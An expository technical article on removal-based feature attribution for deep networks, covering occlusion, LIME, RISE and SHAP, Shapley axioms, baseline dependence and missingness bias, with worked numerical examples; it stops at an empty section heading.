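# Limitations of removal-based feature attribution for deep networks

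## What removal-based attribution computes

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a numerical score for how much it contributed. These parts are called features, and they can be pixels or patches of an image, words of a text, or columns of a table. For example, if an image classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "goldfish", an attribution distributes credit for that probability across the image, and users mostly view the result as a heat map.

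Removal-based attribution scores features by removing some of them, running the model again and recording how the output changes. Four of its best-known methods are occlusion, LIME, RISE and SHAP, which in their basic forms need only the model's inputs and outputs. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) distinguishes removal-based methods from gradient-based ones, which differentiate the output with respect to each input.

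*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) connects removal-based attribution with the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference. The method compares a case that has some circumstance with an otherwise identical case that lacks it, and attributes any change in the outcome to that circumstance. For a neural network, the hard part is producing an input that lacks the feature but is otherwise the same.

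### Why a network cannot simply receive less input

In a linear model $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$, feature $i$ adds $\beta_ix_i$ to the output, which can serve as its attribution score. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that this score measures the feature's contribution relative to the case where the feature equals zero. A deep network has no single coefficient per feature, so a removal-based method makes a comparison by running the network on altered inputs.

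A trained network requires a complete input. Its first layer multiplies every entry by learned weights, so every entry must hold a number. The network treats zero like any other value, and depending on the preprocessing, zero can mean a black pixel or an average one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, notes in passing that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. Every removal-based method therefore needs a convention for converting a subset of features into something the network can process.

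Let $x_S$ be the values of the features in a set $S$. Covert and colleagues require a removal-based method to use a function $F(x_S)$ that equals $f(x)$ when $S contains every feature, and that does not depend on the values of features outside $S$. Some popular techniques fail the second condition. Blurring a region leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains recognisable, so the output still depends on what the blur should have removed. LIME's version for tabular data replaces a category with a draw from the *other* categories, so the replacement carries information about the original.

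One could instead train a separate network for every subset of features, and some early Shapley methods did this with simpler models. The number of networks grows exponentially with the number of features. Chen and colleagues also object that the retrained models are unrelated to the original one, so the scores do not quite explain it.

### Three choices that define a method

Covert and colleagues found that 26 published methods differ only in how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise the results.

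Removal-based methods can remove a feature by setting it to zero or a user-chosen default value, blurring it, sampling a replacement from a generative model, or averaging over values drawn from the data. Most methods then measure the model's prediction on one input, as a probability or as a logit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability). Others measure the loss, or how wrong the prediction is, on one example or over a whole dataset. Loss-based scores measure how much a feature contributes to accuracy, so a feature that pushes the output strongly in the wrong direction would score low. The methods summarise these measurements because $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, which would give too many outputs for a person to read.

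Any option for one setting can be combined with any option for the others, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods this way. Treating the settings separately also makes the established methods easier to compare, since some of them differ in only one setting.

Occlusion is the simplest removal-based method. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered that probability, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". Covert and colleagues classify occlusion as removal by zeros. That fits the original experiment fairly well, because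 Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average image from every input before training, so a mid-grey patch is close to zero in the network's input.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many features at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, or a text into words. They run the model on copies of the input in which random selections of these parts are removed, with removed superpixels greyed out. They then fit a linear model that predicts the model's output from which parts are present, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Only a limited number of coefficients can be non-zero, and these coefficients are the scores. In one demonstration, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data,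 and LIME's highest scores for one post went to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

RISE also relies on random masks but does without the linear fit. For a pixel $\lambda$ of an image $I$, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the score as the average output over the masks $M$ that leave the pixel visible:

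$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. They do not switch pixels off independently, because scattered changes of that kind can swing a network's output the way adversarial noise does. Instead they draw a coarse grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it with smooth interpolation and shift it at random. For a photograph of a flock of sheep that a network had partly labelled "cow", the resulting map placed the evidence for "cow" on the one black sheep.

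SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) scores each feature by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over possible values of the removed features. Their Kernel SHAP algorithm uses the same form of regression as LIME, but with weights that make the coefficients equal to Shapley values.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour explained | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
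| Occlusion | grey patch, close to zero after preprocessing | class probability for one image | drop in output after removing one region from the full input |
| LIME (images) | grey superpixels | class probability for one image | coefficients of a weighted linear fit |
| RISE | zeros, with soft edges | class probability for one image | mean output when the feature is visible |
| SHAP | average over values drawn from the data | prediction for one input | Shapley value |

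### Coalitions and the Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a rule for dividing what a group earns together. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. The problem is to decide how much each employee should receive, given the profit for every possible set of employees.

In attribution, the employees are features. A coalition is the set $S$ of features that a method keeps while it removes the rest, and the value function $v$ assigns a number $v(S)$ to every coalition. For most methods that number is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, in other words $F(x_S)$. With $N=\{1,\dots,d\}$ for the full set, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

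$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$, the amount by which the value rises when $i$ joins $S$. If the features enter one at a time in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ enter before $i$, which happens in $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ of the $d!$ possible orders. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders of entry. The sum has $2^{d-1}$ terms, so software has to estimate it for inputs with many features.

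Two features are enough to see the formula at work. Let

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=2,\quad v(\{2\})=1,\quad v(\{1,2\})=6.$$

If feature 1 enters first, it adds 2, and feature 2 then adds 4. In the opposite order, feature 2 adds 1 and feature 1 then adds 5. Averaging over the two orders gives $\phi_1=(2+5)/2=3.5$ and $\phi_2=(4+1)/2=2.5$, which sum to 6, the value of the full input.

Occlusion starts from the full input and removes one feature at a time. With the same numbers, removing feature 1 lowers the value from 6 to 1, a drop of 5, and removing feature 2 lowers it from 6 to 2, a drop of 4. These scores sum to 9, but there are only 6 units to explain. The surplus arises because 3 of those units ($6-2-1$) appear only when both features are present. Removing either feature eliminates them, so they count twice. Adding each feature alone to the empty input gives scores of 2 and 1,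 which omit those 3 units.

| Summary of the same $v$ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature from the full input (occlusion) | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Add one feature to the empty input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean value when the feature is present (RISE) | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Linear fit, equal weights and no penalty (a form of LIME) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |

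The last two rows agree only because there are two features. An equally weighted fit yields the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, which gives every coalition the same weight and generally differs from the Shapley value when there are three or more features. Covert and colleagues showed that LIME's regression can reproduce the Banzhaf value, the Shapley value or occlusion's one-at-a-time differences, depending on the weights. If RISE's masks keep each feature independently with probability one half, a feature's score equals the average of $v$ over all coalitions, which is 2.25 here, plus half the feature's Banzhaf value. RISE therefore ranks features in the same order as the Banzhaf value, but it gives a feature with no influence a score of 2.25 instead of zero.

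### The axioms and their reach

The usual argument for preferring the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with four properties that seem fair.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the full input and the empty one, $\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i(v)=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores. If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ containing neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$.
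- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value gets nothing. If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$.
- Linearity: scores for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of the separate scores, $\phi_i(\alpha v+\beta w)=\alpha\phi_i(v)+\beta\phi_i(w)$.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, Shapley used three axioms, with efficiency worded to include the dummy property. Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a different set of axioms. The most distinctive of these is consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every coalition.

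The four properties determine the attributions uniquely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reproduces the standard argument, which breaks $v$ into a weighted sum of simple games. Each simple game has value 1 when every member of a group $T$ is present, and 0 otherwise. Dummy gives zero to every feature outside $T$, symmetry and efficiency split the 1 equally among the features in $T$, and linearity lets us add the weighted results. The example above is 2 times the game for feature 1 alone, plus 1 times the game for feature 2 alone, plus 3 times the game for the pair, so feature 1 must receive $2+3/2=3.5$ and feature 2 must receive $1+3/2=2.5$.

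The argument assumes a given $v$, however, and for a network someone has to construct $v$ by choosing a removal rule. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compared several constructions in use and found that they give very different results, which in their view makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a reason to trust any one of them. That verdict is a little harsh, since the theorem still rules out other summaries of the same $v$ for anyone who wants all four properties, but it gives no basis for choosing between value functions. Chen and colleagues warn that the dummy axiom applies to features that never change $v$, which need not be the features that the model's formula ignores. Under some removal rules, an unused feature does change $v$ and so gets a non-zero score without violating the axioms.

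### Three usual value functions

Most work on Shapley-based attribution uses one of three definitions. All three keep $x_S$ fixed, replace the features in $\bar S$ and run the model, but they differ in where the replacement values come from.

The baseline value function uses one fixed reference input $b$, such as a black image or the dataset mean:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S}).$$

The marginal value function averages over values that the removed features take in the data, drawn without regard to the kept ones:

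$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}\sim p(X_{\bar S})}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The conditional value function averages over values that occur together with the kept ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

For example, a model might predict a health risk from height and weight. For a person who is 190 cm tall, the three versions evaluate the coalition that contains only height in different ways. The baseline version inserts one fixed weight, such as the average. The marginal version runs the model with the weight of each person in the dataset and averages the outputs. The conditional version does the same, but only with the weights of people who are about 190 cm tall.

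A marginal value function is the average of baseline value functions whose reference inputs are drawn from the data, so by linearity its Shapley values are averages of the baseline Shapley values. The marginal and conditional value functions are equal when the features are statistically independent. The marginal version is also called "interventional" because it amounts to setting the model's inputs directly.

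Scores called SHAP values may come from conditional, marginal or baseline removal. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, then replaced it with the marginal one by assuming that features are independent, because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. They also offered a further shortcut that assumes a linear model and fills in the mean, which is a baseline. Marginal removal became the default in the SHAP software, but recent studies still choose their own version. *Verified SHAP* (2026), which derives provable bounds on the Shapley values of neural networks, calls the definition of $v$ a central question and adopts the marginal version. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) says the formulations are not interchangeable. The choice of baseline can change the scores a good deal, and researchers disagree about whether marginal or conditional removal is right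 when features are correlated.

### What the axioms leave open

Faithfulness is the degree to which scores reflect what the model's output depends on. Ribeiro and colleagues require it only near the input being explained, arguing that a completely faithful explanation would usually have to be a complete description of the model. The Shapley axioms do not guarantee even this local faithfulness, because they constrain only how scores are computed from the value function $v$, and constructing $v$ from the network can introduce many errors.

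Removal-based attribution leaves open how to represent a missing feature. Part of an image can be replaced with a black patch, and a person's weight can be replaced with another person's weight or with a plausible weight for someone of the same height. The axioms hold equally well for all of these replacements.

Removal-based attribution also requires choosing what counts as a feature. The mathematics works for any division of the input. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) notes that inputs can be grouped at any scale, so a feature can be a whole image instead of a pixel, or a word instead of one of the smaller tokens that language models process. But some divisions cannot express what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of superpixels explains its output, because the tone is a property of the whole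 picture.

The axioms also take for granted that a sum of single scores is a reasonable description of the model. Lundberg and Lee write the explanation as a small model of its own,

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_iz_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is not. In the two-feature example, $\phi_0=0$ and $g$ is exact for the empty input and for the full one. For feature 1 alone it predicts 3.5, where the true value is 2, and for feature 2 alone it predicts 2.5, where the true value is 1. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalition values and only $d+1$ numbers to describe them, and efficiency guarantees a match at just two of those coalitions.

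## How the choice of baseline changes the scores

Removing feature $i$ means setting it to its baseline value $b_i$. Changing the baseline $b$ can therefore change the value of every coalition except the full one, and with it the scores, which are computed from those values.

### A product of two features

The model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ outputs 6 for the input $(2,3)$. With the baseline $(3,1)$, the coalition $\{2\}$ keeps $x_2=3$ from the input and takes $x_1=3$ from the baseline, so $v(\{2\})=3\times3=9$. The table gives the coalition values and Shapley values for this baseline and two others.

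| Baseline | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| $(3,1)$ | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 | −2 | 5 |

The three rows use the same model and input but different baselines. With the zero baseline, adding either feature alone leaves the output at 0. Whichever feature enters second adds all 6 units, so each feature scores 3. With $(1,1)$, feature 1 adds 1 if it enters first and 3 if it enters second, so its score is the average, 2. With $(3,1)$, feature 1 lowers the output in both orders, from 3 to 2 or from 9 to 6, so its score is −2.

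For this model the scores have a simple general form:

$$\phi_1=\frac{(x_1-b_1)(x_2+b_2)}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{(x_2-b_2)(x_1+b_1)}{2}.$$

If $x_2+b_2$ is positive, the sign of $\phi_1$ depends only on whether $x_1$ is above or below its baseline value. The size of $\phi_1$ also depends on $b_2$, the baseline value of the other feature.

Occlusion scores also depend on the baseline. Replacing one feature at a time gives scores of $(6,6)$, $(3,4)$ and $(-3,4)$ for the three baselines. LIME's scores likewise vary with the colour of the mask.

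### The blind spot at the baseline value

If a feature already equals its baseline value, removing it changes nothing, so the dummy axiom requires a score of zero. With the baseline $(2,0)$, the scores in the product example are $(0,6)$, so feature 1 gets no credit even though doubling it would double the output.

For the same reason, a black baseline cannot credit a black pixel, even when the black pixels make up the object. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, ask why the map for a photograph of a killer whale leaves the animal's black parts unmarked. Their article studies integrated gradients, a gradient-based method. It averages the derivative of the output along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

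$$\phi_i^{IG}=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The factor $x_i-b_i$ produces the same blind spot. For the product $x_1x_2$, the integral gives exactly the Shapley scores in the table, so the article's argument about baselines applies here too, though its measurements may not.

Sturmfels and colleagues also give the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient has a blood sugar of 0, blood sugar gets a score of zero with an all-zeros baseline, although that level would be fatal.

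Chen and colleagues note that a mean baseline also biases scores towards zero for image regions that resemble the mean. Larger features reduce this bias somewhat, because a superpixel matches the baseline only if all of its pixels do. With a grey mask, a plain grey wall would still score close to zero, and switching to a black mask would cause the same problem for shadows instead.

### Every baseline is a possible input

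*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) had already identified a more general cause of the blind spot. A baseline must come from the same space as ordinary inputs, so the network cannot distinguish a real value that equals the baseline from a placeholder for a missing feature.

Zero was the customary baseline at the time, and Ancona and colleagues partly justify it. If a network has no additive bias terms and its activation functions pass through the origin, an all-zeros input gives an output of exactly zero for every class. They report that the output is often near zero even with biases, and conclude that zero is "reasonable, although arbitrary". In their own experiments on handwritten digits, however, the background was −1 and the pen stroke was 1, so removing a pixel by setting it to zero turned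 it grey, halfway between the background and the stroke.

The alternatives to zero are possible inputs as well:

- The mean of an image dataset is a dull, nearly uniform picture. In a table, the mean of a yes/no column is a value that no row contains.
- A blurred copy resembles an out-of-focus photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues add that it favours fine detail, since a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes under blurring.
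- Random noise can land close to a pixel's true value by chance, and that pixel then gets almost no credit.
- A mask token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary with its own learned vector. The network processes it like any other token.

Sturmfels and colleagues also tried to avoid the blind spot for pixels that match the baseline. They used the valid image farthest from the input as the baseline, so every pixel differed from its baseline value. But each baseline value depends on the original pixel, so the baseline still contains a good deal of the information it is supposed to remove.

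Scores under an all-zeros baseline can depend on how the data are coded. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a linear model predicts an outcome from height, weight and gender. If men are coded as 0, a man's gender gets a score of 0. If men are coded as 1, and the model's coefficients are adjusted to keep every prediction the same, his gender gets a score of −10. The score changes because the all-zeros baseline represents a man under the first coding and a woman under the second. A mean baseline gives the same score under both codings, but it represents a person who is half male and half female.

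### How much the choice matters on real models

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on Inception V4, an image classifier with over 80% accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection. They computed integrated gradients for 1,000 correctly classified images, then replaced the highest-scoring pixels with either mean values or blurred ones and measured how far the output fell. Baselines drawn from the training images or from uniform noise mostly did best, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test blurred the pixels. A baseline seems to have an advantage when the test represents missing pixels the same way it does. The researchers ask whether the noise baseline would benefit similarly if the test inserted noise, and they don't name a best baseline.

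Sarpong and Commey say the article shows that switching between zero and mean baselines can change the sign of most features' scores. The article doesn't report how many scores change sign, and its maps plot absolute values, which would hide such changes.

More recently, Xu, Chau and Burden (2025) measured removal methods directly in *From Abstract to Actionable*. They explained predicted house prices in King County, Washington, using more than 560,000 sales records. Their models were tree-based, not deep networks, but the removal rules work the same way. To compare the rules on one scale, they divided the difference in floor-area scores by the difference in floor area for 500 pairs of homes.

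| What replaces the removed features | Mean score per square foot |
|---|---|
| Zeros | \$94.74 |
| Feature means | \$149.43 |
| Values from all training homes (marginal) | \$172.08 |
| Values from a clustered summary of those homes (marginal) | \$259.86 |

In a purely additive model, changing the baseline shifts every home's floor-area score by the same amount, so the difference between two homes stays the same. Apart from estimation error, the gap between the results for zeros and means must therefore come from interactions. In the product example, each unit of $x_1$ above the baseline adds $(x_2+b_2)/2$ to its score, which depends on the baseline value of the other feature. Here, with a zero baseline, the score for extra floor area is based partly on its effect in homes with a quality grade of zero.

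There is less evidence from deep networks. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) applies feature attribution to neural operators, networks that predict how physical fields such as heat or airflow develop. Each feature is a region of the input field. The paper mostly uses a zero baseline because it is easy to interpret and allows comparisons across samples, but reports that this baseline sometimes creates physically implausible artefacts that hinder the network's prediction.

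Their measure of faithfulness cannot show which baseline is better, because it checks how well sums of scores reproduce $v(S)$ over 10,000 random coalitions, and $v$ already depends on the baseline. For example, if the function is the sum $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2$ instead of the product, at the same input $(2,3)$, the baseline $(0,0)$ gives scores of $(2,3)$ and the baseline $(3,1)$ gives $(-1,2)$. Both sets of scores reproduce their own coalition values exactly, so both would get a perfect result, but feature 1 raises the output relative to the first baseline and lowers it relative to the second. Similar faithfulness under two baselines is therefore weak evidence that the choice between them is harmless.

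### The defence that attribution is a contrast

Sarpong and Commey argue that baseline dependence is usually not a failure. By the efficiency property, scores sum to $f(x)-f(b)$, so they explain why the output is $f(x)$ instead of $f(b)$. In the product example, the scores for the three baselines explain why the output is 6 instead of 0, 1 or 3. These are different questions, so there is no reason to expect them to have the same answer. In their view, baseline dependence is a failure only when researchers do not say which baseline they used or when they present the scores as canonical.

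They also argue that when two methods use different baselines or value functions, their disagreement reflects those choices and is not evidence about the model. The gender example fits this view. The scores of −10 and 0 are both right, because the first comes from comparing a man with a woman and the second from comparing a man with a man.

The total is hard to dispute, but its division between the features is more open to question. Someone might ask why the output is 6 for $(2,3)$ but 3 for $(3,1)$. The Shapley scores also depend on the outputs for the hybrids $(2,1)$ and $(3,3)$, which they did not ask about. Occlusion gives different scores for the same contrast, −3 and 4. Stating the baseline makes the comparison clear, but the user still has to accept that the hybrids are meaningful and that the Shapley value is the right way to divide the credit.

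The defence is harder to make when a user doesn't specify a contrast. Suppose a radiologist asks which parts of a scan led a network to report a tumour. A defender can reply that the question is incomplete, which is probably true. But the radiologist doesn't want a comparison with a black rectangle and most likely has healthy tissue in mind, so the baseline should show healthy tissue. Disclosing that the baseline was black would let another researcher reproduce the heat map, but the map would still be based on the wrong comparison.

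The contrastive defence works only for baselines that correspond to a comparison somebody wants to make. Zeros, blur and noise rarely correspond to one, and they are common defaults because they are convenient.

### Averaging over many baselines

The most common remedy is to average the scores over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data. This gives the Shapley values of the marginal value function. A black pixel can then get a nonzero score, because most of the baseline images are not black at that position. Chen and colleagues recommend using a distribution of baselines rather than a single one, partly for this reason.

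Averaging takes more computation. In the housing study, explaining one prediction took 0.08 seconds with zeros and 1.83 seconds with the marginal version. Sturmfels and colleagues likewise found that, with the same number of samples, integrated gradients converged more slowly when averaged over baselines.

Sampling baselines also replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution. Drawing each pixel independently from uniform noise ignores how strongly neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Drawing whole training examples preserves that resemblance within the baseline, but mixing them with the input can still create implausible combinations. Sampling from the conditional distribution tries to prevent this. Even a seemingly technical choice, such as whether to summarise the reference data, can affect the scores. The two marginal versions in the housing table differ only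 in whether the reference homes were the full training set or a clustered summary of it, yet the mean score per square foot rose by about half. Xu and colleagues found that the most important of three selected features also changed, from the home's quality grade to its floor area.

An average can also hide disagreements of sign. In the product example, the baseline $(1,1)$ gives feature 1 a score of 2, and the baseline $(3,1)$ gives it −2. Averaging over the two gives

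$$\left(\frac{2-2}{2},\ \frac{3+5}{2}\right)=(0,4).$$

Feature 1 now has the same score as a feature that the model ignores, although it matters against each baseline separately. The blind spot is now at $x_1=2$, the mean of the two baseline values. Adding the zero baseline gives averages of 1 and about 3.7. These suggest that feature 1 has a weak positive effect, and the score of −2 is still not visible in them. Software that computes scores one baseline at a time could report their spread with almost no extra computation.

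Readers of an averaged score also cannot see what the input was compared with. For one home of 1,360 square feet, the marginal version attributed a reduction of about \$97,000 to floor area. Xu and colleagues point out that the explanation gives no reference floor area for checking that figure.

### Choosing a reference case or a neutral one

If the user has a comparison in mind, a real reference case is the most natural baseline. Xu and colleagues follow the practice of estate agents, who value a home by comparing it with a similar one that sold recently. In one explanation, the home had 430 fewer square feet than the comparable home, which lowered the predicted price by \$27,000, and its traffic noise was two levels lower, which raised the price by \$38,000. A feature that both homes share, such as a postcode, gets a score of zero, which is useful here because it can't explain a difference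 in price.

Using a similar case as the baseline requires as little computation as using zero, and it should produce fewer implausible hybrids. But the data must contain a good match. Xu and colleagues warn that matches may be hard to find in sparse or high-dimensional data, and that outliers may have none. The scores for an individual home also depend on which comparable home the researcher picks. The baseline can also be a group. Chen and colleagues describe explaining an older man's predicted risk of death relative to other older men, since a comparison with the whole population would mostly reflect his age.

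Another option is a neutral baseline, an input that carries no evidence either way. One could look for it by running an optimiser until the network's output reaches an uninformative value, such as equal probabilities for all classes. Chen and colleagues caution that a neutral baseline may not exist. An equally serious problem is that many different inputs usually produce the same neutral output. Suppose 0 is the neutral output for the product $x_1x_2$. The inputs $(0,0)$, $(0,5)$ and $(4,0)$ all produce it, but as baselines they give the input $(2,3)$ scores of $(3,3)$, $(8,-2)$ and $(-3,9)$ respectively. The search therefore needs a further criterion, such as closeness to the original input or resemblance to the training data, and the scores would then depend on that criterion. In an image model, an unconstrained search could easily end on a meaningless pattern of pixels that happens to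 produce the neutral output.

### Reporting the choice

Disclosure is the cheapest of the remedies. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution:

1. the model, its training context and the output to explain
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing before display
3. the baseline or reference distribution
4. the value function or perturbation distribution
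5. the path or the scheme for sampling coalitions
6. which axioms hold
7. the approximation budget, random seeds and uncertainty
8. the results of sanity checks, such as whether the scores change when the network's weights are randomised
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known failure modes that apply

The recommended practice is to report the exact baseline used and, if it is a distribution, its source and the number of samples. One example entry specifies a Gaussian blur of 30 pixels, and another specifies 1,000 reference records from the training data. Reporting how the scores are displayed is also important, because a heat map of absolute values would show scores of 2 and −2 at the same brightness.

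The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard. It would make many apparent contradictions between studies easy to trace, but it gives no guidance on which baseline to use. A researcher could fill in all ten items for a black baseline without answering the radiologist's question.

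## How networks react to masked inputs

The product $x_1x_2$ follows the same rule for every pair of numbers, so an unusual baseline affects its scores only through arithmetic. A trained network is less predictable because training fits its outputs to inputs that resemble the training data, and its outputs on other inputs can depend heavily on incidental factors such as the architecture and the random starting weights. Masked inputs are often unlike the training data, or off-distribution, because few photographs contain dozens of black squares.

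Masking therefore removes information from an input and also adds a pattern that did not occur in training. Suppose the probability of "goldfish" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when a black square covers some of the water. The water may have been evidence for a goldfish, or the square's sharp edges may have been evidence for another class. Occlusion gives the patch a score of 0.4 in either case.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" for the systematic errors caused by the masking itself.

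### A measure of missingness bias

One way to detect the bias is to compare how often a network predicts each class on clean inputs and on masked ones. Let $p_k$ be the share of clean inputs that the network assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ the share of masked inputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, define the bias as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

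$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

The masks remove each feature independently with a fixed probability. The divergence is zero if masking does not change the share of predictions in each class, and it grows as predictions on masked inputs concentrate on classes that were less common before masking.

For example, suppose a network labels half of a set of clean brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy". After masking, it labels 90% of them "healthy". The bias is

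$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.529-0.161\approx0.37\text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The largest possible value here is $\ln2\approx0.69$, when every masked scan gets the same label.

The measure compares only totals, so the bias would be zero if masking switched equal numbers of predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumour". It can also be positive for a network that handles missing information perfectly. If 60% of patients are healthy and the mask hides the whole scan, the best guess for every patient is "healthy", and the bias is $\ln(1/0.6)\approx0.51$. Averaging predicted probabilities instead of counting predicted classes would avoid this second problem, because the ideal prediction for a fully hidden scan is 60% "healthy". With predicted classes, a large value is more convincing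 when the masks leave most of the evidence visible.

### Crossword puzzles and mazes

Jain and colleagues compared two classifiers of similar size on 10,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so needs a complete grid of pixels. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into 16×16-pixel patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position.

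The transformer allows a different kind of removal, called token dropping:

1. Convert all the patches into tokens as usual.
2. Delete the tokens of the patches to remove, and leave the position codes of the others unchanged.
3. Pass the smaller set through the remaining layers, which accept any number of tokens.

No placeholder pixels enter the network. For the ResNet, the researchers painted the same patches black.

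When half of each image was removed at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which reasonably describe a grid of black squares. For a photograph of a flatworm, the ResNet predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. The transformer predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug", and its predictions across the dataset stayed spread over the classes.

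Losing half an image could explain some errors, so Jain and colleagues also tried removing the least relevant patches first. The ResNet's predictions still changed quickly. They ranked the patches using a gradient-based map from a ResNet-50, which is only a rough guide to relevance. They also used WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning, to measure how closely each changed prediction was related to the original. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the old ones.

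The bias also appeared in other convolutional networks, with superpixels instead of square patches, and with mean or random colours instead of black. Very large patches and blurring both reduced it, though blurring leaves some of the information in place.

The main comparison changes both the network and the removal method, so it is hard to attribute the lower bias to token dropping alone. In an additional experiment, the researchers painted patches black for the transformer as well. The transformer still showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Much of the difference therefore came from the networks themselves.

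### The effect on LIME

To test whether the bias affects explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 random masks per image. They repeated this with eight mask colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the sets of top-scoring patches by Jaccard similarity, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 20 patches that share 10 have a similarity of $10/30\approx0.33$.

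The ResNet's explanations for different mask colours agreed barely more than random lists of patches did. Some disagreement would be normal even for a well-behaved network, because each colour is a different baseline, but with agreement near chance, a user could rely on little in the explanations. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because token dropping uses no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they were correct.

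Jain and colleagues next ran a top-k ablation test, which removes the $k$ highest-scoring patches and records whether the prediction changes. If the scores are good, removing those patches should change the prediction sooner than removing random ones. The test compared four sets of scores for each network: its own LIME scores, those of the same architecture trained from a different random start, those of the other architecture, and random scores.

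On the ResNet, all four sets of scores changed the predictions at about the same rate, so random scores did as well as LIME's. On the transformer, its own scores did best, followed by those from a transformer initialised differently, while the ResNet's scores and the random ones had little effect.

The ResNet result does not prove that its LIME scores were random, because the test also blackens patches. If almost any set of black squares changes the prediction, the test cannot distinguish good scores from bad ones. Jain and colleagues interpret the result the same way. The missingness bias may have distorted the explanation, the test or both.

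### Transformers are not immune

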